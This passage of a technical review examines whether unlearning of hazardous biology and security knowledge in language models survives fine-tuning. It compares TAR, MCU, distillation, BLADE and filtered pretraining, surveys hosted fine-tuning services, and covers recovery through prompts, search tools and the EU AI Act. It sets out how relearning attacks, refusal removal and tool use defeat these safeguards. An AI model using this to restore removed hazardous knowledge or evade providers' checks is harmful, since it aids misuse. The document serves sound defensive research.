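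Each customer has a different tuned model, so unlearning settings that work for one model may remove too little knowledge from another or damage it too much. The finding about recent data suggests that unlearning would be slowest for a customer who had just trained on the hazardous text. It is less clear whether knowledge from pretraining counts as recent once training on a customer's data has brought it back. The theory covers only methods that rely on the forget set alone, which excludes RMU and K-FADE. The researchers also unlearned a behaviour rather than hazardous facts.

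When repeating the unlearning, the provider should also use the customer's tuned model as the reference. RMU, for example, keeps activations on harmless text close to those of a reference model. If that reference is the original base, RMU will penalize the customer's improvements and push the model back toward the base. *Not All Change Is Damage* identifies a related problem in unlearning meant to withstand later training. If the reference predates an update, the method can count useful learning as damage and suppress the new skill along with the returning knowledge.

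### The cost per adapter

The amount of text in the K-FADE experiment gives a rough idea of what a fresh run costs. Each of the four biology steps used 2,500 passages from the forget set and 4,000 from the retain set, all 512 tokens long. In total, that is

$$4 \times 6{,}500 \times 512 \approx 13.3 \text{ million tokens}$$

This would cost about $330 at the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for tuning GPT-4o. That is nearly three times the average price of the fine-tuning jobs in Egler and colleagues' audit study. A provider would pay less than the retail price, but K-FADE also needs extra passes through the retain set and time to invert the matrices. In tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, the time for most of this work was roughly proportional to model size.

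The provider could save time by estimating $G$ once and reusing it. McKinney and colleagues point out that later unlearning requests are then very fast, because the provider needs only a new gradient from the forget set. But the stored $G$ would describe the base model's weights, not the customer's tuned weights. A method for image classifiers in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) has a similar limitation. It stores gradients in advance, and after fine-tuning the developer has to recompute them over both the original and the new data. For a large language model, reprocessing all the pretraining data for each customer would be infeasible.

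Storage and serving could cost more than computation. Suppose RMU changed every weight in three of GPT-3's 96 layers. The provider would have to store about 5.5 billion changed weights for each customer. These would take up 11 gigabytes, roughly 145 times as much as the 75-megabyte adapter in the earlier calculation, and customers would no longer share a base model. The provider could instead confine each customer's repeated unlearning to a second small adapter, though this might limit how well the unlearning works.

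Re-applying a stored change avoids most of this overhead. Since $u$ is the same for everyone, the provider can prepare one copy of the base with $u$ applied a second time and attach any customer's adapter to it. For GPT-3, that would take another 350 gigabytes in total, regardless of the number of customers. If customers need $u$ applied at different strengths, the provider could keep a few copies, each at a different strength.

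The provider can test each tuned model on the unlearned subject and repeat the unlearning only for those that show recovery. If 1,000 of 100,000 models failed the test, repeating the unlearning at $330 each would cost $330,000, compared with $33 million for all of them. Testing first would also spare most customers the side effects of repeated unlearning.

### Honest customers in biology and security

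Repeating the unlearning would most harm customers whose work is close to the forget set. McKinney and colleagues looked for the ordinary instructions for which unlearning most changed Zephyr's answers. After K-FADE, the model produced gibberish when asked how a virus enters a host cell and when asked to compare two DNA sequences from a gene. After RMU, it couldn't summarise short passages about smallpox or Ebola. After ELM, which mainly harmed programming, it replied with unrelated sentences when asked to explain a few lines of simple code.

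These are the worst cases out of 30,000 instructions, and most answers changed far less. But a company that teaches virology or reviews software would send requests like these every day. It may also have bought fine-tuning because the base model was weak on its subject. If the training improved the model on that subject, the provider might mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge when it tested the model, and repeating the unlearning would remove what the company had paid for.

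Li and colleagues recognised this problem from the start. Their method removed knowledge of introductory computer security as well as virology, though it preserved college-level biology and computer science. They warned that unlearning knowledge with both good and bad uses could hurt defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability. For professionals, they proposed approved access to an unrestricted model, which may suit a large laboratory better than a small publisher.

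K-FADE protects whatever is in its retain set, so the provider could also limit the damage by adding the customer's examples to that set before repeating the unlearning. For a publisher of biology textbooks, this might preserve much of the training. But if another customer had uploaded hazardous text, the same step would protect the knowledge that the provider was trying to remove. The provider would therefore have to decide which examples were safe to protect, and current data filters are poor at distinguishing harmless biology from hazardous biology.

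## Unlearning designed to survive later training

A provider that repeats the unlearning for every customer has extra work each time. If the base model's unlearning survived fine-tuning, the provider would need to do it only once, and customers could keep sharing that model. Researchers have tried to build such a model in four ways: simulating fine-tuning during the unlearning, changing the parts of the activations that recover slowly, training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, and leaving the unwanted material out of pretraining.

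### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed TAR for models that anyone can download. They first push the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values, which is ordinary unlearning. Then they run 750 rounds of rehearsal. In each round, TAR fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how the copy handles hazardous text. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is

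$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{T}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{R}\,L_{R}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$. The term $L_T$ penalises signs of hazardous knowledge at those weights, $L_R$ protects ordinary behaviour, and the two $\lambda$'s set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how $\theta$ affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats each attack as adding a fixed change to the weights.

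The choice of $L_T$ mattered a lot. When the team maximised the attacker's loss, it rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack but stayed low in the later ones, so the attacker only had to keep training. They switched to maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The model's predictions then stayed highly uncertain through all 64 steps.

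On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 28.1%. The team then fine-tuned the model in 26 ways, usually for 500 steps, after which accuracy averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. Training against short attacks gave some protection against attacks nearly eight times as long.

TAR reduced accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to biology from 67.3% to 54.7%, and Che and colleagues found that their TAR model could barely write fluently. With a quarter of the weight on resistance, accuracy on those subjects was 62.5%, but WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attacks averaged 39.9%. The rehearsals also require 48,000 simulated training steps (750 × 64).

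TAR's protection depends on which attacks are simulated during its training. With an early version, training on harmless text and then on biosecurity text raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7%. After the team added a short version of this attack to the simulations, the figure fell to 29.7%. Resistance to adapter training was uneven, and in runs of 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the training data. As described earlier, Rosati and colleagues overcame TAR's resistance much sooner at most training settings.

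Ordinary customers could still use a TAR model for some purposes. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a customer whose data includes material from the forget set may get a poor model. A biology publisher would struggle to avoid this, because the provider is unlikely to show customers its forget set.

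### Directions that recover slowly

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Activations on the forget set vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along the many minor ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measured how far unlearning and relearning moved the activations along each direction. Unlearning moved them mostly along the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor directions.

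Their theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ as approximately

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. When training has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only 4.5% along the minor one. After ten times as many steps, that figure reaches 37%, and after a hundred times as many it reaches 99%.

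According to this formula, unlearning along minor directions only delays recovery. The researchers argue that the protection should last longer than that, because minor directions hold details particular to each text, so different training examples change the weights in ways that mostly cancel out. Both the formula and this argument rely on approximations that suit small changes to the weights.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of each activation $h$ before calculating the unlearning loss:

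$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and the other $v_k$ are the directions of greatest variance. The loss depends only on what remains after these directions are removed, so training is much less likely to alter them.

For their best biology result, the researchers combined MCU with two other techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the model's fact-storing blocks away from their original directions. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) removes common directions from each weight update. Together, the three lowered accuracy on a set of WMDP-Bio questions from 64.0% to 22.8%. In Deeb and Roger's test, after 100 passes of training on four-fifths of the forget set, accuracy on the remaining fifth reached only 26.4%. Unlearning lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 64.5%, a far smaller loss than TAR's.

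CIR accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, retraining brought accuracy back to 57.5% with MLP Breaking and MCU, compared with 29.7% for MLP Breaking and CIR without MCU. Adding MCU to those two lowered accuracy by another 3.3 points, or roughly one question, since the held-out fifth contains only about 29. MCU also helped on two other models: accuracy after retraining was 28.1% instead of 33.3% on Gemma2-9B, and 26.1% instead of 35.5% on Qwen3-8B. On the cybersecurity questions, however, MCU came second to sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Accuracy after retraining was 31.6% with MCU and 28.5% with sharpness-aware minimisation.

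The researchers also tested an attack in which someone with the original model trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only to 28.0%. A fine-tuning customer couldn't attempt this attack because it requires access to both models' activations.

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) also alter a model's activations, but to remove toxic language. They train a small classifier to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones, while the language model learns to make the two indistinguishable. They report that the model resists relearning in tests with 10 toxic examples and with 1,000 harmless ones. Toxic language is more a habit of expression than a body of facts, so this resistance may not extend to knowledge of biology.

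### A fresh set of weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues began with an experiment that separates a model's outputs from what its weights contain. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two almost matched. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same outputs.

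All three models now behaved alike, but when the team fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the others. The team got the same result with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. An unlearning method could therefore produce ideal outputs and still leave the model able to relearn the unwanted skill quickly.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. A provider normally has no model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher and started the student from random weights. The student relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than its teacher, sometimes almost as slowly as a model pretrained without it. The student had learned the teacher's behaviour without receiving the weights that held the suppressed knowledge.

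When unlearning produces a poor teacher model, the student model is weaker. In the arithmetic test, the teacher produced by RMU solved only 62% of additions and subtractions and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems. A method that maximises entropy produced a teacher that solved 80% of additions and subtractions and 1.3% of the unwanted problems, and its student was harder to retrain.

Training a student from nothing costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this cost, the team developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

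$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. The unlearned model then teaches the damaged one until it regains most of its useful ability. A larger $\alpha$ makes the model more resistant but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

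These results come from models with 100 million and 300 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, which is closer to a commercial model, UNDO slowed relearning in every WMDP test, but MMLU fell by 4.88% and other methods balanced the two about as well. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This explanation is plausible, and a developer with more compute could test it.

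Developers often distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one anyway. If they apply unlearning to the large model first, the small one becomes more resistant to relearning at little extra cost. The large model doesn't gain this resistance, so a provider that wants to offer fine-tuning on it would have to pay to distil it into a new model of the same size.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

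If a model never learns the unwanted material, fine-tuning has no suppressed knowledge to restore. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data makes open-weight models more resistant to tampering. Lee and colleagues treat filtering as the gold standard, and they used distillation to try to match the resistance of their filtered models, such as the English-only one.

The difficulty is finding the hazardous material. The same facts can appear in a research paper, a lecture or an exam, and the prompts in *Deep Ignorance* show how easily a language model can turn a scientific text into a lecture or an exam while keeping its technical detail. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous, and a filter removes 99% of the hazardous documents and 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would miss 1,000 hazardous documents and remove about 10 million harmless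 ones. Many of the harmless documents removed would probably be about biology, so the model would become less useful to the same customers that unlearning tends to harm. The model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from the science it did learn.

Filtering also requires a developer to choose what to exclude before pretraining begins. If the developer later decides that another subject is hazardous, or a person asks it to erase their data, it must either retrain the model or use unlearning.

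### Resisting prompts but not training

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a recent method that does well until someone retrains the model. BLADE raises the model's uncertainty about each forgotten token, but only up to a limit:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 0.7\log V - H\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, and $\log V$ is the maximum possible entropy for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Once $H$ reaches 70% of that maximum, BLADE stops raising it, which limits the damage to other knowledge. BLADE also repairs the model's retained abilities before each forgetting step.

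On TOFU, a one-billion-weight Llama model unlearned with BLADE kept as much general ability as a model never trained on the forgotten authors. Prompts written to get around the unlearning worked on fewer than 3% of questions. But when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned BLADE models for one pass through forget sets of 40 to 400 question-answer pairs, a combined score for forgetting and retained ability fell by an average of 69%. A drop of that size would take a score of 0.80 to about 0.25. In the same experiments, another method scored about that low when its model still gave the "forgotten" answers an average probability of 85%.

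This test used the forgotten answers as training data, so it can't show whether the model recovered them or learned them again. Still, BLADE's design makes recovery likely. It adds a LoRA adapter on top of frozen weights, so all the information in the original model is still there. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that the training does just enough to hide the forgotten text.

### Comparing the methods

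These results don't support a ranking. Some researchers trained their models on the material they later tested, while others held part of it back. The models also differ in size by a factor of about 90.

| Method | Weights in model | Later training and result | Cost | General ability | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 8 billion | 26 attacks, usually 500 steps; WMDP-Bio averaged 35.2% | 48,000 simulated steps | MMLU outside biology fell from 67.3% to 54.7% | An average hides the attacks that worked |
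| MCU with CIR and MLP Breaking | 8 billion | 100 passes through four-fifths of the forget set; WMDP-Bio reached 26.4% | 1.5 to 2.2 times as many unlearning steps as without MCU | MMLU fell from 65.1% to 64.5% | Only about 29 test questions, all held out of the retraining |
| UNDO, language and arithmetic | 0.1 and 0.3 billion | Up to 500 steps; matched filtering at its strongest | 60–80% of retraining | Repair aimed for 95% of the unlearned model's | Artificial tasks; retrained directly on the unwanted skill |
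| UNDO, WMDP | 2 billion | Seven attacks; slower relearning than without UNDO | A short distillation | MMLU fell by 4.88% | Other methods struck a similar balance |
| Filtered pretraining | 0.1 and 0.3 billion | Up to 500 steps; slow relearning | Full pretraining, with all data labelled | No test on neighbouring subjects | Unwanted data was unusually easy to separate |
| BLADE | 1 and 3 billion | One pass through the forget set; combined score fell 69% | Usually 1.5 to 2 times the training time of other methods | Little or no loss on TOFU | Invented facts; retrained on the forgotten answers |

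Of the methods tested on real hazardous-knowledge questions, MCU with CIR best combines resistance to later training with general ability, but a larger test could easily change that. Distillation has the clearest explanation of why it works, though its strongest results come from the smallest models.

### A customer who supplies the knowledge

None of these methods can permanently prevent a customer from teaching the model the missing material. In the earlier toy example, the five facts in the customer's data came back even after complete removal. Lee and colleagues' filtered models began to learn Korean once the team trained them on it. At best, removal makes a model as slow to learn the subject as one that was never trained on it.

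TAR tries to go further by making the model learn hazardous subjects poorly, and in many of its developers' tests this worked for a few hundred training steps. A customer may be able to upload far more data than those steps would use. Lee and colleagues' longest Korean runs used about 8 million tokens, while Azure's 512-megabyte limit allows about 128 million tokens of English, at roughly four bytes per token.

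This customer is also the easiest to catch, because the upload must contain the hazardous text in some form. Resistant unlearning and data screening therefore complement each other, because the unlearning guards against recovery from harmless data and the screening targets data that teaches the subject directly.

### When moderate resistance could be enough

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it for as long as they like, try any settings and share the first version that works. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around a safeguard like theirs. But a fine-tuning provider decides how much training to sell. If recovering the unlearned knowledge takes 1,000 training steps and no customer can buy more than 500, a safeguard that would fail on an open-weight model may be enough.

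A limit of 500 steps would still let many ordinary customers run useful jobs. In batches of 32, 500 steps cover 16,000 examples, enough for three passes through about 5,300, and Microsoft recommends using hundreds or thousands of examples. But where customers can continue training a model they have already tuned, the provider would have to count steps across all the jobs used to train it. Otherwise, a customer could reach 5,000 steps by running ten jobs of 500.

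The provider would also have to limit the size of each step. In the recovery formula, $c$ grows with the step size, so doubling the step size halves the number of steps a customer needs. This is consistent with Rosati and colleagues' tests, in which TAR lasted longest at the gentlest training setting.

A provider could also improve TAR by simulating the exact fine-tuning options its service offers during TAR training. It knows which adapter sizes, optimiser and step sizes customers can use, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to guess which training methods attackers will choose. TAR improved after its developers added the missing attack, which suggests that this would help, particularly since the original version gave uneven protection against adapters.

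The evidence for relying on a service's limits is indirect. Tamirisa's team found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps and that longer rehearsals extended it, but they attacked an open-weight model on their own machines, without a service's restrictions. The minor-component and distillation experiments also used open-weight or purpose-built models.

Before relying on a step limit, a provider would need to measure how quickly its model recovers the unlearned knowledge at every fine-tuning setting it sells, using harmless data from related fields as well as the forget set. If the fastest recovery reached the provider's threshold in 600 steps, the provider might cap total steps at 300 and test the model at each checkpoint. If recovery took 20 steps, as it might with RMU, any limit low enough to prevent it would be too low for useful fine-tuning.

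## Hosted open-weight models and recovery without training

A cap on training steps works only while the company that sets it also keeps the tuned weights to itself. Hosts of open-weight models usually let customers download the weights. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, treats this as a reason to choose such a host. OpenAI's tuned models can be used only through its service, while a researcher who tunes a model at Together AI can download the adapter and share it so that others can reproduce the results.

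### What the hosts allow

Liu and colleagues used Tinker, a service run by the AI developer Thinking Machines, to tune DeepSeek-V3.1 to recite books. Tinker offers only adapter training, on open-weight models with between one billion and more than a trillion weights. Customers can supply their own loss functions and training loops as well as data. This makes screening harder, because a model can learn quite different things from the same text depending on the loss function.

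Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how customers can download their tuned weights or publish a checkpoint for other Tinker users to load. It describes no way to upload an adapter trained elsewhere, though the company's terms allow for hosting customers' own models. Under its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), Thinking Machines may review customers' data and activity, automatically or by hand, but doesn't have to. It can immediately suspend a customer who breaks its usage policy. Other customers get 30 days to export their weights after a contract ends. The company doesn't promise this to a customer who broke the policy, but that customer may already have downloaded the weights.

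Together AI's customers can have the company host their tuned model or download it themselves. The company also accepts adapters and complete models trained elsewhere. Before anyone can deploy an uploaded adapter, an automatic check confirms that the file is in the right format and fits its base model, but it does not test what the model knows. Together AI's terms of May 2026 allow it to monitor use and suspend a customer who poses a credible risk of harm. They also let customers choose zero data retention, in which case the company keeps no prompts or answers that it could later search for patterns of harmful use.

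Fireworks gives customers the most freedom to download and upload models. Its *Deploying Trained Models* explains how to download an adapter and its base model and merge them on the customer's own machines. According to its *Custom Models*, customers can also upload adapters or complete models from elsewhere, which stay private unless the customer publishes them to everyone with a Fireworks account. The checks described there are technical, such as whether all the required files are present.

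Crusoe, a cloud company, launched a similar service in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* reports that customers train adapters on models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, then deploy the result at Crusoe or download it. Crusoe records which data and settings produced each tuned model. If a tuned model regained hazardous knowledge, this record could help explain how.

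Some hosts only serve adapters that customers trained elsewhere. Cloudflare allows up to 100 adapters per account, each smaller than 300 megabytes (*Using LoRA adapters*). That size limit is four times the size of the GPT-3 adapter in the earlier calculation.

| Host | Can customers download tuned weights? | Does it accept outside adapters? | Checks and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Yes, for open models | No upload route in its checkpoint guide | May review data and use; usage policy; suspension |
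| Together AI | Yes, as an adapter or merged weights | Yes | File format and compatibility; may monitor use |
| Fireworks | Yes, with the base model | Yes | Technical checks on uploads |
| Crusoe | Yes | By arrangement, for custom deployments | Keeps a record of data and settings |
| Cloudflare | Customer already has the adapter | Yes | Limits on file size and rank |

### Who could unlearn again

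Suppose a developer unlearns hazardous biology from a model and releases the result, $W + u$, for anyone to download. A customer tunes it at Fireworks, which now holds $W + u + c$. The developer can't repeat its unlearning on the tuned weights because it never receives them and may not know they exist.

Fireworks could change the weights, but it has neither $u$ nor the developer's forget set. The developer can't safely send it $u$, because anyone who has both the released model and $u$ can subtract one from the other:

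$$(W + u) - u = W$$

The result is the original model with all its hazardous knowledge. A closed-weight provider doesn't have this problem, since it never releases $W + u$. The developer could share its forget set instead, but then every host would hold a collection of hazardous text.

A host could also assemble its own forget set and run unlearning again on each tuned model. This is feasible for biology, at roughly the cost per customer estimated earlier for K-FADE, but for personal data the developer would have to tell the host whose data to remove. The host would have little commercial reason to do this, because its customers chose an open model partly because they could change it, and a customer who objected could take the same adapter to a competitor.

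When a customer uploads an adapter trained elsewhere, the host has no training data to inspect. It can still question the base model about the unlearned subject with and without the adapter. It could also monitor the directions in which the adapter changes the model's activations, as Zhong and Raghunathan did. Fireworks accepts adapters with ranks from 4 to 64, so it would have at most 64 such directions to monitor for each weight matrix.

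A customer can also divide the work between hosts. If a company trains an adapter at Crusoe and serves it from Fireworks, neither host has both the training data and the requests. Fireworks might find a long series of biology questions more worrying if it knew what the model had been trained on. Once the customer runs the model on its own machines, neither host can observe its use or disable the copy by cancelling the customer's account.

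Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between letting people send requests to a model and releasing its weights. It argues that the host can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access, whereas a release is irreversible. The host keeps this control only if it keeps the tuned weights. Tinker's customers can export tuned versions of open models, but anyone can already download the base models and tune them elsewhere, so allowing exports gives up less control than it might seem.

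When Thinking Machines decided whether to release its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, it assumed that users would remove the refusals. It fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, among other subjects. They remained comparable to existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that releasing them would add little risk. This approach estimates what a model can do after its refusals are gone, and it doesn't depend on unlearning. A model with suppressed knowledge would also need a test of whether further training brought that knowledge back. Thinking Machines regards removing dangerous knowledge, by filtering the pretraining data or by later changes, as an open research question.

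Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids people who download these models from removing built-in safety measures to produce prohibited content, such as help with biological weapons. If the company had unlearned a subject, the rule could plausibly cover someone who restored that knowledge to produce such content, but it wouldn't cover a textbook publisher whose biology exercises restored it by accident. The company also has no technical way to find out what someone does with a downloaded copy.

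### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

A customer who only sends requests doesn't change the model's weights, so the model neither unlearns nor relearns anything. But a language model can use information included in a request. Suppose unlearning has removed all knowledge of castling from a language model used in a chess program. If a user explains in two sentences how the king and rook move, the model can then recommend castling in that user's game. The explanation doesn't carry over to the next conversation, so someone would have to repeat it.

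Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that this ability limits even perfect unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model without the unwanted data. Retraining affects only what the model learns in training, and a useful model keeps a great deal of neighbouring knowledge and the ability to reason with it. A user can therefore describe the missing concept in terms of what the model still knows, and the model can use it as if the unlearning had never happened. They conclude that developers who want to control what a model produces also need to filter its inputs or outputs.

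The conclusion follows if the aim is to prevent a model from ever helping with a subject. It matters less if the aim is to prevent users from learning facts they don't have, since anyone who puts a fact into the prompt already knows it. Both aims matter for hazardous biology. Unlearning would deny a novice the missing facts, but a trained biologist who could supply them might still benefit from the model's help in combining them.

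Prompts can also bring out knowledge that they don't contain, but they did so much less effectively than training in Che and colleagues' experiments.

### Letting the model search

With a search tool, the model can look up a missing fact, so the user doesn't need to know it. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (August 2026). They unlearned facts about 100 public figures, and separately the contents of the *Harry Potter* books, from small open-weight Qwen models. They then asked each model about the forgotten material with and without tools, which included web search, Wikipedia and local databases on the same subjects.

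Their score for the public figures measures how much of the correct answer appears, in order, in the model's reply:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest shared sequence of words}}{\text{length of the correct answer}}$$

One question was which collection of novellas marked Stephen King's departure from horror (*Different Seasons*). Without tools, the original model answered *The Dark Tower* and scored 0. With a search, it found the right title and scored 1. The table gives average scores out of 100, with lower scores meaning more forgetting. The unlearning method was NPO.

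| Model and subject | Original, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, public figures | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, public figures | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, public figures | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B, *Harry Potter* | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, *Harry Potter* | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 |

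In the largest model, unlearning cut the score by more than half without tools but by only 0.7 points with tools. On Qwen-3-4B, tools also raised scores by 15 to 25 points after unlearning with each of three methods other than NPO.

Part of the rise could have come from the instructions and format used for the tool-using version, so Chen and colleagues also ran that version of Qwen-3-4B with its tools switched off. The unlearned model scored 45.8, barely more than the 44.6 it scored in an ordinary conversation. Switching the tools on raised its score by 22.8 points, compared with 12.4 for the original model, which already knew more of the answers. The models generally used their tools more often after unlearning.

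### Regained or supplied

These scores don't show where each answer came from. If an unlearned model reads a book's title on Wikipedia and repeats it, the answer came from the search tool and isn't evidence of whether the unlearning worked. If the search fails and the model still answers correctly, it has recovered knowledge that remained in its weights.

At least one of the published examples looks like the second case. The researchers asked where King, a writer known for horror and suspense, was born. Without tools, the unlearned model replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. With tools, it searched, reported finding nothing specific about the birthplace, and then correctly named Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". This counts as recovery through tools in the score, although the answer probably came from the weights.

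However, a model's account of where it got an answer is weak evidence. In another example, a model that had been trained further named the wrong author of a story collection and added that "external knowledge" confirmed it, although its search had found no such confirmation.

Researchers could separate the two sources by replacing the search results with irrelevant text. If $a$ is the score without tools, $b$ the score with irrelevant results and $c$ the score with real ones, then

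$$\text{regained} \approx b - a, \qquad \text{supplied} \approx c - b$$

With scores of 30, 38 and 86, about 8 points would count as regained and 48 as supplied. Those 48 points could still include some stored knowledge that the real results prompted the model to recall. To detect that, the researchers would have to give the same results to a model that never learned the material.

A provider testing whether a customer's training has restored unlearned knowledge should therefore switch off all tools. Otherwise it might attribute to the training an answer the model had just looked up. It also needs a test with the customer's tools connected if it wants to know what the finished product's users can obtain.

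### Training a model not to look things up

Chen and colleagues added a second stage of training to try to prevent models from recovering unlearned material through tools. After unlearning, the model practises answering questions with tools, and another model scores each attempt. On questions about the unlearned material, a safe refusal earns 1 point, a risky search loses half a point and revealing the answer loses 2 points. On other subjects, the model earns points for correct answers and loses them for needless refusals.

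This lowered Qwen-3-4B's score on public figures with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, close to its 45.1 with tools switched off. Qwen-3-8B's score fell from 86.0 to 33.8. Qwen-3-4B still used a tool on 63.6% of the forgotten questions, down from 76.6%, so it often searched without giving the answer. Its score on related facts it was meant to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

The extra training was less effective when the prompt told the model to retrieve information before answering. That instruction raised the trained model's score from 47.5 to 59.6. It raised the score of the model without the extra training from 68.6 to 89.9.

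The method is meant for models that other companies download and connect to their own tools. But a company with the weights could also fine-tune the model, and the researchers didn't test whether the method withstands that. Its second stage mainly teaches the model to refuse, and refusals wore off faster than unlearning in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. The method might therefore work when a company adds a search tool to a general writing assistant, as in the researchers' example, but not when a company wants to recover the information.

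A host can also use a filter outside the weights to check the search results and the model's answer, because the results pass through its machines before the model can use them, even if the customer ran the search elsewhere. This may achieve little for forgotten text that is easy to find online, since the customer can read the same web page without a model. Filtering makes more sense where the provider has its own duty not to reproduce something, such as a copyrighted book. Chen and colleagues are concerned with cases in which the model must not disclose the material, wherever it came from. They don't claim that every answer retrieved from a cited source is a failure of unlearning.

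### Who is responsible for a modified model

The hosts' contracts place most of the responsibility on the customer. Thinking Machines accepts no liability for creating tuned models, and its customers must follow the base model developer's licence. At Together AI, the developer's licence overrides the host's own terms if the two conflict.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the "provider" of a general-purpose model, including keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. In a fine-tuning service, a customer who sells the tuned model fits this definition better than the host that ran the training.

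European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification, unless the original is one of the very large models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

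A common estimate of the computation needed for training is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it is trained on. A job that trains all the weights has the same $N$ as the original training, so the threshold becomes

$$\frac{6ND_{\text{tuning}}}{6ND_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{tuning}}}{D_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

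Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a customer would have to tune it on more than 5 trillion. That would take about 39,000 passes through the largest file Azure accepts, which holds roughly 128 million tokens. Training an adapter would take even more passes because it uses somewhat less computation per token.

If the customer doesn't know how much computation training the original model took, the guidelines use fixed thresholds: a third of $10^{23}$ operations for most general-purpose models, and a third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk. For a model with eight billion weights, the lower threshold corresponds to about 700 billion tokens, or some 5,400 passes through the same file. No small fine-tuning job could reach it, and the Commission expected few modifications to do so at first.

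Restoring unlearned knowledge takes far less training than the threshold for becoming a provider. The largest datasets in Che and colleagues' experiments held at most 205,000 tokens, and one pass through a dataset of that size uses about one 24-millionth of the threshold amount of computation for Llama 3.1. A company could therefore undo a developer's unlearning without becoming the provider of the modified model. At its strongest setting, Lee and colleagues' distillation method needed 60–80% of the computation of full retraining. A company that applied it at that strength to someone else's open-weight model would probably become the provider of the safer version.

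The threshold suits documentation rules, since a company that trains on a few hundred examples has little to document. But it is a poor guide to whether a modification has made a model more dangerous. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, and the Commission could add a criterion based on what the modified model can do. This has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce model providers' duties took effect.

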